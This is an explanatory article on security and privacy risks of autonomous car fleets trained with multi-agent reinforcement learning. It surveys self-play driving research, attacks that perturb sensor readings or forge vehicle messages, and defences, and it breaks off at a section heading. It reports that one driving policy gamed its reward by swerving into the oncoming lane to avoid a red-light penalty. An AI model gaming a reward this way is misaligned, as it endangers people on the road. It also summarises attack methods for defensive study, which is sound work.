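# Security and privacy risks to passengers and bystanders from autonomous vehicle fleets trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning

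## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and where it meets real cars

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a family of methods for training several decision-makers at once, by trial and reward, in a shared environment. It suits traffic because when a car changes lanes, the cars around it respond. A controller trained only among vehicles that ignore it learns something false about lane changes. Researchers and some companies therefore train simulated cars together, so that each learns to drive among cars that respond to it.

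An attacker may be able to make such controllers fail through false sensor readings, false radio messages, the behaviour of other road users, corrupted training, or a break-in to the systems that run a fleet. The cars also record the streets they drive through and the people who ride in them. These risks fall on passengers, who have at least chosen the service, and on nearby pedestrians, cyclists, residents and other drivers, the bystanders who have not. How exposed either group is depends first on where MARL is actually used on the roads, and it is used less widely than the volume of research might suggest.

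### One car joining a motorway

A car on a slip road may have a few hundred metres in which to join a motorway. In reinforcement learning, the car's learned controller is called the *agent*. Several times a second it receives an *observation*, which gives the car's speed, the distance left, and the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles, but not what those vehicles are about to do. The agent then chooses an *action*. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a University of Tartu study, let the agent choose ten times a second among seven levels of acceleration, from hard braking to hard acceleration, and thirteen steering angles.

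The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each step. A few weights in it determine much of what looks like a driver's temperament in these systems. In the Tartu set-up, the agent earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint on its route and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) with C = 1, the penalty for a collision is 3.5, which equals the reward for fourteen waypoints. With C = 0.05, the penalty is smaller than the reward for a single waypoint, so training does little to discourage the agent from taking tight gaps.

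The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, nearly always a neural network whose weights, θ, training adjusts. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, set out the standard adjustment, the policy gradient, which in the notation used here reads:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | o; θ) · G ]

Here π(a | o; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, and G is the return, the sum of the rewards that followed. If braking early led to a high return, the update makes early braking more likely in similar situations. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a crash ten seconds ahead counts about 37 percent as much as a crash now. Most of the systems described below use proximal policy optimisation, a refinement that limits how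 far one update can move the policy. They also use a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected reward from a situation to help judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

### Many cars learning together

Once the cars on the main carriageway are learning too, the formal model becomes a partially observed Markov game. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, most of them at the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, use it under its other common name, partially observable stochastic game. Its core is a list of seven things:

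- I = {1, …, n}, the agents: the joining car and the vehicles already on the motorway.
- S, the possible states, each a complete description of the scene, including whatever no single car can see.
- Oᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive.
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. The actions of all agents at one moment form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
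- rᵢ, the reward that agent i receives.
- γ, the discount factor.

Each agent seeks the policy that maximises its own expected return, Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t) ].

Learning is difficult because P and rᵢ depend on the joint action, not on one car's choice alone. The other drivers are also being updated, so the joining car's environment keeps changing for reasons the car can't observe, a problem called non-stationarity. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of cars. In the Tartu simulator, each car has 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, so ten cars have about 4 × 10¹⁹ joint actions at every step.

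*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a common remedy, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the cars, while each policy receives only its own car's observation. Developers discard the critic after training. In the merge, the critic's estimates can take into account that a lorry in the near lane has begun to brake behind a van, and the joining car's policy learns from those estimates. On the road, the car has to infer the braking from the lorry's speed. The scheme has a weakness when all agents share one team reward, because some can receive it without contributing.

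Another approach, self-play, trains a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself. The advantage, as Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *TerraZero*, is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Usually every car in the scene runs the same network, called a shared policy, on its own observations, and the network learns from all the cars' experience. If a fleet ran one shared policy, all its cars would be prone to the same mistakes.

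Self-play also establishes driving conventions, which may differ from human ones. A Markov game usually has many Nash equilibria, joint policies in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. For example, everyone could keep left or everyone could keep right. Copies of a policy can therefore share a habit that would baffle a human driver.

### Three ways onto the road

A developer can use multi-agent training just to produce a good driving policy. The finished policy runs on a car that exchanges no data with nearby cars and treats them, whether or not a human is driving, as part of its environment. Attackers can target such a car through its sensors, its training, or the way they drive near it, but they cannot forge messages between cars because there are none.

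*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 86 studies, gives three typical cases of cooperation between connected cars: platooning, in which vehicles follow one another closely to improve traffic flow; cooperative merging; and junctions where vehicles negotiate the crossing order instead of using traffic lights. The cars exchange positions, speeds and intentions, and an attacker could falsify or intercept any of these messages.

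The agents can also be speed-limit signs, traffic signals, or parts of the dispatch system that assigns a fleet's vehicles to riders. An attacker who corrupts one of these affects many vehicles at once, most of them driven by people with no connection to the system.

### Self-play drivers in simulation

Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for training driving policies by self-play. The team built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained one policy in it over 1.6 billion km, roughly 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They put the price of simulation below $5 per million km, so the whole run cost at most about $8,000. Each simulated world holds up to 150 agents, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all running the same network of six million parameters.

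The training used no human driving data. The agents share one network but behave differently because the simulator randomly draws each agent's reward weights for collisions, red lights, lane-keeping and comfort, and gives them to the network as input. Some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a small number drive against the traffic. Each agent observes its neighbours' positions and speeds but not their destinations or reward weights, so it has to cope with whatever they do.

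In simulation, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, more than 3 million km, between incidents. According to Sisask and colleagues, this figure comes from a long self-play evaluation, so the same policy also drove the surrounding vehicles. Gigaflow's results in other traffic are strong, but they are less useful for judging how long the policy can drive without an incident, because the test scenes last seconds or minutes. On the Waymax benchmark, where scripted vehicles follow the recorded paths of human drivers, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged five to be avoidable errors by their own policy. On a second benchmark, nuPlan, they counted 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios and did not find the policy at fault in any of them. None of these tests included a driver trying to cause a crash.

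In 2026 several groups extended the method. Wu and colleagues, at the company Applied Intuition, argued that Gigaflow's world was too narrow because it had a small family of synthetic maps, one physical model for every class of road user, and no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers. Their simulator, TerraZero, takes only the road geometry from real driving datasets and adds randomised hazards of those kinds. Its policies, also trained without human demonstrations, reached the top of nuPlan's standard test and of InterPlan, a harder suite built around rare interactions. They also drove on the left in left-hand-traffic cities without being explicitly told to.

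All of these policies take a list of objects and lanes as input, whereas a real car sees the road through cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap in three steps. The team first trained a small teacher policy by self-play on object lists. They then put a larger, camera-based student in control of every vehicle in a simplified rendered world and trained it to match the trajectories the teacher would have driven from the same situations. Finally, they retrained only the student's perception on paired simulated and real images. *TerraTransfer* (2026) pursues a similar aim with a teacher trained in TerraZero. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, Rowe and colleagues' best student scored 38.5, against 38.1 for the strongest rival trained on human driving, and completed about half of the route distance on average. That score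 is competitive, but the student is still far from ready to carry passengers.

Other self-play results are weaker. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to run a real car. With networks a tenth of the size and far less simulated experience, their policies scored around 30 on a set of standard test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They also found the policy exploiting a flaw in its reward. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line that triggers the penalty. On a real street, this would put people in the oncoming lane at risk.

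Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how often a policy with alien driving conventions causes collisions. They trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward (+1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road), then placed it among replayed human trajectories from 10,000 scenarios it had not seen in training. It caused a collision in 2.1 percent of them. When they added a penalty for straying too far from an "anchor" policy, trained to imitate human drivers on 30 minutes of recorded driving, the figure fell to 0.7 percent. Replayed humans cannot react, so the test is an imperfect stand-in for real traffic, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the risk came from the policy's unfamiliar habits, since its vehicle control was already good.

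It is unclear whether the other simulated cars need to be copies of the learner. In *DriveZero* (2026), policies trained with up to ten copies of themselves did about as well as one trained alone among recorded and scripted vehicles. The two set-ups differed in training length and in the number of simulated worlds run in parallel, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company can plausibly reach a similar standard without multi-agent training.

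### Two systems on Interstate 24

Learned controllers have also run on a public motorway near Nashville, Tennessee, in two projects that people outside the field easily confuse.

In November 2022 a research consortium drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 to damp the stop-and-go waves that form in heavy traffic. The learned controllers set the cars' speed but did not steer. Jang and colleagues trained them as single agents and did not train them to take account of one another. The training simulation held one automated car, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it and a recorded speed pattern ahead. On the road the cars did not communicate with each other. The only thing they shared at run time was a central server, which sent them information about conditions ahead based on commercial traffic data about three minutes old.

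The speed-limit signs on the same road are the clearer case of MARL in public use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, treated each overhead sign as an agent that picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph every 30 seconds. They trained eight agents with shared parameters on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. The agents were rewarded for recognising congestion, lowering speeds smoothly ahead of a queue and keeping traffic moving. After testing 34 agents in simulation, the team switched on 67 over 17 miles of road in both directions on 8 March 2024. By the end of April the signs had made about 10 million decisions, affecting some 8 million trips. Fixed rules can override the policy, but up to 98 percent of its decisions took effect unchanged.

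These agents depend on one another at run time. Each takes as input the limit that its downstream neighbour intends to post, and a hard rule keeps it from posting more than 10 mph above that value. One sign wrongly held at 30 mph would therefore cap the next three upstream at 40, 50 and 60 mph. The rule protects drivers from sudden drops in the limit, but it would also carry the effect of a false value upstream for a few signs. This would affect ordinary motorists, who are bystanders to the system.

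| System | Several learning agents in training? | Several learned agents in operation? | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Yes, up to 150 | No: one car among scripted traffic in the benchmarks | Simulation |
| TerraZero | Yes | As a driver, no; as simulated traffic, yes | Simulation |
| Camera-based student of Rowe and colleagues | Yes | No | Simulation and recorded real sensor data |
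| 100-car test | No | 100 cars at once, with no learned coordination | Interstate 24, November 2022 |
| Speed-limit signs | Yes, 8 | Yes, 67 | Interstate 24, from March 2024 |

### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, trains its driving software with reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the software practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, while a separate model, the Critic, gives feedback on its driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, and that this makes reinforcement learning practical. Waymo does not say in either post whether the reacting vehicles run copies of its own software, which would make this self-play, or models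 of some other kind. It also does not say in them whether its cars coordinate their driving on the road.

Waymo (2023) wrote that its driver learns from road events across the whole fleet, but this learning happens between software versions, which is different from cars agreeing on who goes first. Remote staff also answer cars' requests for help, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), but the car stays in control and may weigh their input against other information. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society on an incident in which robotaxis blocked one another argues that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats the vehicles as independent when they form one system.

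PlusAI is more explicit about training. It says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that its truck-driving system, SuperDrive, practises in simulated traffic made up of agents trained by self-play. Engineers can make this traffic more difficult, for instance by ordering 60 percent of the vehicles to change lane at once. The research version, by Qiu and colleagues, uses one policy for cars and articulated lorries. It reached its goals without collision in 96.3 percent of 512 recorded highway scenes that were not used in training. PlusAI also uses a separate safety layer to screen the learned planner's proposals. Its account covers the simulator and does not disclose whether its trucks exchange information with each other on the road.

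The evidence for Tesla is thinner because Demontis and colleagues mention it only in passing, alongside Waymo, as a company that uses reinforcement learning in its cars. They don't establish whether several agents learn together. None of these companies has described, in these accounts, a commercial fleet whose cars run a cooperating policy. Attack studies that assume such a fleet therefore rely on a setup that research groups have simulated but that operators, as far as these disclosures show, have not announced.

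### Who might attack, and what they can reach

Demontis and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal can be an integrity violation, which makes the agent take a wrong action, such as steering out of its lane; an availability violation, which stops the agent from working; or a privacy violation, which extracts information about the system or the data behind it.

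Some attackers can interfere with training, while others can act only on a finished policy. Their capabilities also depend on whether they can alter or only observe the environment, the state, the observations, the actions or, during training, the rewards. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker without inside knowledge often trains a substitute model, develops an attack against it, and relies on that attack also working against the original. Gigaflow's low training cost suggests that a substitute driving policy need not be expensive.

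Demontis and colleagues call the white-box setting unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. "Unrealistic" is fair when the attacker is a stranger at the roadside, but less so for a supplier or employee who may have the model's weights. Sorting attackers by their position relative to the system makes such differences clear.

| Attacker | What they can touch | Likely aims | Who bears the harm |
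|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user | The scene itself: their own movements, objects and markings, what the sensors pick up | Wrong action, stoppage | Passengers and bystanders |
| Rider | The cabin, the doors, the ride request | Stoppage, disclosure | Other passengers; people stuck behind a halted car |
| Rogue car in a cooperating group | Its own messages and actions, and so its neighbours' observations | All three | Passengers and bystanders |
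| Supplier | Sensors, software components, simulators, training data | Wrong action, disclosure | Passengers and bystanders, across a whole fleet |
| Insider | Rewards, model weights, remote-assistance tools, recordings | All three | Passengers and bystanders |
| Outside hacker | Any networked system they can enter: servers, updates, traffic feeds, stored data | All three | Passengers and bystanders |
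| The operator | Everything | Disclosure, by putting recordings to new uses | Passengers and bystanders, who may never find out |

In Gigaflow's design, driving style remains adjustable after training through the same inputs that carried the random reward weights. An insider able to change those inputs could make a cautious driving policy aggressive without altering or replacing the network. This risk is inferred from the published design, not from any known incident.

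The three goals have received very uneven attention. Most of the attacks in the survey by Demontis and colleagues aim to cause wrong actions. The attacks it classifies under stoppage mainly spoil training, so that the agent never learns to drive properly. Attacks that slow down a running system exist for other kinds of machine learning, but the survey found none against reinforcement learning. For passengers and bystanders, though, a car halted in a live lane is a stoppage whatever caused it. On disclosure, the survey found one line of attack, which copies a policy by observing its behavior, and it lists the recovery of sensitive driving data from a trained model as future work.

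The survey found few attacks designed for several agents. Researchers can apply single-agent attacks to each car in turn, but this may not capture how the cars affect one another. Nearly all the tests took place in simulators, and most of the attacks have never been tried on a real car. Demontis and colleagues think this is probably because autonomous vehicles are expensive. The studies also tend to leave out sensor noise, delay and weather. Only a minority of the attacks work without inside knowledge of the target. Defences are even rarer, and the survey found only one tailored to driving.

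## False sensor readings

A driving policy acts on what it observes, so an attacker who can alter its observations can change how the car drives without touching its software. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a single simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car observes its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, and chooses an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². With true readings, a policy trained by ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO) completed every turn. When an attacker could shift each observed value by up to 0.05 on the network's input scale, the policy completed 1 percent of turns and crashed in the rest.

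### How a small change becomes a wrong action

The attacker uses gradients, as the developer does, but to change the policy's input instead of its weights. The attacker picks a harmful action, such as accelerating into a gap that is about to close, then moves every number in the observation a small step in whichever direction brings the policy's output closer to that action. Fan and colleagues repeat this step 50 times, keeping each number within the perturbation budget, β, of its true value.

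Small changes are enough because they add up. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the same team, uses an observation of 26 numbers and an action scaled from −1 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that changing any input by one unit changes the action by one unit. With β = 0.05, an attacker who changes all 26 inputs by 0.05 in the right directions shifts the action by 26 × 0.05 = 1.3, about two thirds of its full range. Random errors of up to the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the action by about 0.15.

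An attacker can cause failures by interfering only occasionally. Wei and colleagues let an attacker alter the sensor readings at most five times in an episode of up to 30 decisions. At β = 0.03, this cut a PPO policy's success rate from 100 to 18 percent.

### How the error reaches other cars

Cars near the attacked one respond to what it does. If a false reading makes a merging car pull into a gap too early, the lorry behind it brakes, and the car behind the lorry then detects the braking. Every reading after the first is accurate.

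*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) measured how far the damage spreads among three cooperating cars at a T-junction in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The cars share one policy, which takes a small camera image and five numbers such as speed and distance from the road centre. The attacker alters only the image, pushing the car towards more throttle and the wrong steering. The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes in which each car reached its goal, after multi-agent PPO training with no defence.

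| Camera attacked | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 66 | 78 |
| Car 1 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Car 2 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Car 3 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| All three | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Attacking car 3 alone cut car 1's success rate from 100 to 60 percent and car 2's from 66 to 10 percent, although nobody had tampered with their cameras. The cars share processed camera data, so false data passed between them may have caused some of this harm, but the experiment does not separate that from the effect of bad driving. A failure can be a collision or a car leaving its lane, and either puts the passengers of all three cars at risk, along with anyone in their path.

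### The attacker's problem as a formula

Wang and colleagues' attacker simply pushes one car towards dangerous controls. A more careful attacker would look for the most harmful changes that also go unnoticed. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this down for "safe" MARL, in which the agents maximise a team reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a set threshold. In their driving environment, the cost rises whenever two nearby cars are only a short time from colliding. With β for the budget, the attacker's problem is:

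maximise J_C(π_δ)

subject to ‖δᵢ(t)‖ ≤ β for every compromised car i at every moment t, and J_R(π_δ) ≥ J_R(π) − η

Here δᵢ(t) is the change to car i's observation, π is the cars' joint policy acting on true readings, and π_δ is the same policy acting on altered ones. J_C is the expected total safety cost, J_R is the expected reward, and η is the largest drop in reward that would go unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues set η to zero in their experiments, so an attack counts as stealthy only if the average reward is at least as high as normal.

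False sensor readings can make a car drive less safely while increasing its reward. Driving rewards usually favour speed, and a car that takes tighter gaps arrives sooner. An operator who monitored only journey times might not notice a problem.

### The MinMax attack

Zhu and colleagues' own method, MinMax, first picks a harmful target action for each compromised agent. It then uses the repeated gradient steps described above to find changes to the observations, within β, that bring each policy's output as close as possible to its target.

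The method differs from earlier attacks mainly in its first stage, which picks the targets jointly because actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, when two cars approach a junction, one can yield if the other speeds up, or wait if the other fails to yield. An attacker who considers each car separately may find little to gain from either change, but making both changes causes a crash.

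The first stage also allows for the corrections that the other agents will make:

a*_M = arg max over a_M of [ min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v) ]

Here s is the scene, a_M the actions of the compromised agents, a_U what the uncompromised agents would normally do, and v their corrections, which Zhu and colleagues limit to a small range. Q is the critic's estimate of future safety cost. The inner minimum gives the corrections that would reduce the harm most, and the outer maximum gives the targets that do the most harm despite them. This variant is called MinMax-C, and in a second variant, MinMax-R, Q estimates reward instead, which helps keep the attack hidden.

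Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, six agents control the parts of a running robot, and in another they control a pair of robot hands turning objects. Only the third involves driving, with six cars at a junction without traffic lights. The detailed results come from the robot-hand task, which adds one point of cost for every step in which a particular finger bends beyond its permitted range. The table gives the average cost per episode at β = 0.06 for four safe training methods. Max-Cost is an earlier attack that also uses the cost critic but ignores the corrections.

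| Training method attacked | No attack | MinMax-C, one agent | Random noise, three agents | Max-Cost, three agents | MinMax-C, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

MinMax-C beat Max-Cost in every row, but the margins were modest. The 95 percent interval for the gain included zero in four of the twelve comparisons, which covered one, two and three compromised agents. Random noise did about as much damage as MinMax-C to two of the four methods. However, it also lowered the reward by 5 to 8 percent, which a monitor might catch, so the advantage of MinMax-C against those two methods was that it was harder to detect.

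There is less evidence from driving. In the only experiment, which had a single compromised car at β = 0.04, the full method caused a higher average cost than a version without its target-selection step. With one compromised car there are no joint targets to choose, so the attack's central idea remains untested in traffic.

### Do safety constraints help the attacker?

Zhu and colleagues argue that safety constraints can create a weakness. When agents trained to stay within a shared safety limit have reached it, and one agent's action would push the group over, the others' best response must include a change that fully offsets the increase. An attacker who knows the limit can therefore predict part of that response and plan around it.

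One result partly supports the argument. At the junction, the corrections MinMax-C predicted matched the uncompromised cars' next actions more closely than the predictions of a version without that step. But Zhu and colleagues did not run the same test on agents trained without safety constraints, so they have not shown that the constraints made the cars more predictable.

The closest comparison comes from the two single-car studies, which attacked policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard method, with and without a safety constraint. At β = 0.03, Fan and colleagues found that the constrained policy did worse, completing 17 percent of turns against 35 percent. But Wei and colleagues, who limited the attack to five moments, found that it did better, at 68 percent against 43. Neither study involves cooperating cars, so the claim about shared limits is plausible but unproven.

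### How much the harm could grow

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. For an attack on m agents at a single step, the rise in expected safety cost is at most:

2 m² β L c ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

L measures how sharply a policy's choice of action can change with its observation, c measures how much one agent can affect the safety cost, p is the highest probability that any joint action leads to an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. The number of compromised agents, m, is squared because two effects multiply. Each compromised agent adds up to βL to the shift in the group's behaviour, for a total of up to mβL, and m agents can change the cost by up to m times as much as one.

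Compared with one compromised agent at β = 0.02, the upper limit on harm is nine times as high with three agents at the same β, three times as high with one agent at β = 0.06, and 27 times as high with three agents at β = 0.06. If these limits are any guide, an attacker gains more by compromising more cars than by distorting one car's readings further.

These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them. In the robot-hand results, going from one compromised agent to three multiplied the added cost by 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the training method. Raising β did not always help the attacker. The formula is also crude, because with γ = 0.99 the bracketed term lies between 99 and 100 for any p, so the limit is almost the same on an empty road as in a near miss.

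The square rule also holds for only one step. The limit for a whole episode has an extra term that grows with m³β². With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and β = 0.02, going from one agent to three multiplies the permitted increase in cost by about 23, and tripling β multiplies it by about eight.

### What real sensors permit

MinMax assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the policy, the state of the whole scene and the critic, which developers normally discard after training. Someone who copied the software from a parked car would probably get the policy but not the critic, whereas an insider with the training files could have both. The attack may also be too slow for driving. With two compromised agents, it took about 0.6 seconds of computing per step on the robot hands, and it would have to run much faster to keep up with a car that makes ten decisions a second.

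Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train substitute models instead, but they have not tested this. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that requires neither knowledge of the policy nor a substitute for it. The attacker records the agents' observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others'. Cars at one junction see much the same scene, so the predictions should be accurate. The attacker then chooses the changes to the observations that make the predictions as inaccurate as possible, which leaves the agents with conflicting pictures of the scene. The attacker still has to be able to read and alter the observations.

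That is a serious restriction, because the numbers these attacks change exist only inside the car. In the studies by Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, the observation is a list of distances and speeds, produced by perception software that the simulation leaves out. A stranger at the roadside cannot add 0.03 to one entry, and would instead have to fool a camera or lidar so that the software made exactly that mistake at the right moment, without changing the other entries. Software that tracks vehicles over time might also reject a car whose position and speed did not match.

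Calling a change to sensor readings "small" can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues' car observes vehicles up to 200 metres away. If that range is scaled to 1, a change of 0.05 shifts a vehicle's observed position by 10 metres, far more than ordinary lidar error.

The camera attack by Wang and colleagues starts closer to the sensor, but it recalculates changes across the whole image for every frame, so the attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the computer. Fan and colleagues note that researchers have misled perception systems by physical means such as printed patches, but describe these attacks as costly, sensitive to conditions and hard to transfer from one setting to another. None of the experiments in this section attacked a real sensor. Their assumptions fit a supplier, an insider or a hacker who already has access to the vehicle's systems better than they fit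 a passer-by.

Sensors can give false readings without an attack. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both flawed sensors and malicious changes as sources of uncertain observations, and tests small errors in every agent and larger errors in one. Heavy rain over a whole fleet would resemble the first case, and a damaged camera on one vehicle would resemble the second.

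### Training against false readings

The main defence against false readings is adversarial training, in which developers attack the policy while it learns. The three driving methods below also penalise the policy for acting differently on an altered reading than on the true one. They differ in the attacker used in training and in what else they add.

Wang and colleagues add an estimate of collision risk. For each pair of cars, they calculate when each would occupy the area where their paths cross, then divide the overlap of the two periods by their combined span. If one car would be there 2 to 4 seconds from now and the other 3 to 5 seconds from now, the risk is 1/3. Another network learns to predict long-term safety from these risks, and a constraint steers the policy away from states that the network rates as unsafe.

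In Fan and colleagues' IGCARL, the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for collisions, so it can plan a series of changes to the sensor readings that ends in a crash. The driving policy must also choose actions that the attacker's critic, given the true readings, rates as unlikely to cause a crash. Wei and colleagues' CARRL trains the driving policy against an attacker that can attack at most five times per episode. Because attacked moments are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them.

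| Method | Success without attack | Success under attack | PPO under the same attack | Average speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three cars, all cameras attacked | 94–100% | 78–90% | 0–40% | Not reported |
| IGCARL, one car, β = 0.05 | 100% | 87% | 1% | 12.57 m/s (PPO: 13.05) |
| CARRL, one car, β = 0.05, at most five attacked moments | 100% | 96% | 13% | 10.98 m/s (PPO: 12.97) |

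Fan and colleagues report that the IGCARL attack improves success by at least 27.9 percent over the best rival. This is a relative gain, from 68.17 to 87.17 percent of turns at an attack budget of β = 0.05, and it applies only to the two larger budgets they tried. At β = 0.01, IGCARL succeeded in 96.0 percent of turns, slightly behind three rivals, and at β = 0.03 it succeeded in 74.5 percent. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so unless the team trained a separate policy for each budget, the stronger attack missed crashes it could have caused.

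In normal driving, IGCARL is only about 4 percent slower than PPO. CARRL is 15 percent slower, a delay that passengers and the drivers behind them would share. IGCARL's protection is also limited. At β = 0.07, IGCARL crashed in 39 percent of turns, though every competing method did worse.

At the T-junction, the three cooperating cars with the defence succeeded at least as often as PPO cars, even without an attack. Most of the improvement over PPO came from the risk estimate, since a version without the defensive constraints did almost as well in normal driving. The defended cars did worse at a busier four-way junction with seven other vehicles, where each car succeeded in only 76 to 80 percent of episodes without an attack and in 42 to 58 percent when all three cameras were under attack.

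Each team tested its defence mainly against the kind of attack it had trained on, so the results overstate how well the defences work. Wei and colleagues also tested against an attacker that could alter every reading. In that test, CARRL had a 27 percent lower collision rate than a version trained against constant attacks, though it completed slightly fewer turns. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained cooperating cars alongside an agent that learns to inject faults. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, they report safety and efficiency close to fault-free levels at a simulated merge.

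As a complementary check, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed cost while the system is running. An alarm based on this comparison could catch an attack that leaves rewards normal, provided the observed cost comes from readings the attacker has not altered.

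## False messages between vehicles

An attacker usually needs access to a car's own systems to alter the data its driving policy receives. Cooperation weakens that barrier because cooperating cars act on data from other vehicles, so an attacker who controls one car can send false data to the rest without breaking into their systems. The large operators have not announced fleets that cooperate like this, so the evidence comes from simulators, recorded data and a few trials with real sensors.

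### What the cars send

The simplest message gives the sender's position, speed and heading. Cars that use collaborative perception also share information from their sensors, so that a car can detect a cyclist hidden from it by a van. They can share raw lidar points (early fusion), a list of detected objects (late fusion), or a *feature map* (intermediate fusion). A feature map is a grid over the road in which each cell holds numbers that the sender's neural network computed from its sensor data. It takes less bandwidth than raw points and keeps more detail than an object list, and most research now uses it.

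The receiver first uses the sender's reported position to convert the data to its own viewpoint. With object lists, it then merges overlapping boxes. With feature maps, it combines the values from the cars' maps cell by cell, often with learned weights, and runs an object detector on the output. The planning software uses the combined result.

Agents trained together can also learn what messages to send, because a message can be part of the action that the reward shapes. In *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), simulated cars driven by language models write to one another in English. Every half second each car chooses a driving command and a message, and the others receive the message at the next step. After a failed run the agents discuss what went wrong and keep notes for the next attempt. Cui and colleagues assume that all the cooperating cars are trying to help one another,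 and a compromised car breaks that assumption. Honest messages also create a privacy problem, because they reveal where cars and people are.

### What a signature proves

Security standards for V2X radio cover access control and message integrity. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a certificate from an authority it trusts. The receiver can then tell which enrolled device sent the message and whether anyone altered it on the way. A stranger with a radio at the roadside has no valid key, and cannot change a signed message without invalidating the signature.

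A compromised car is still an enrolled device, so if an attacker alters its lidar points or feature map before signing, the car's software signs the false data as usual. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of attacker, who controls one participating car but cannot break the cryptography. Secure hardware that attests to the integrity of the perception software could reduce the risk, but the paper describes it as hard to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks.

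An insider can also inspect the perception model, which attackers on sensor readings often cannot do. A car needs a copy of the model to take part, so an attacker who owns a car can examine that copy. Assuming white-box access is therefore reasonable here, though it is hard to justify in many attack studies.

### One false sender among several

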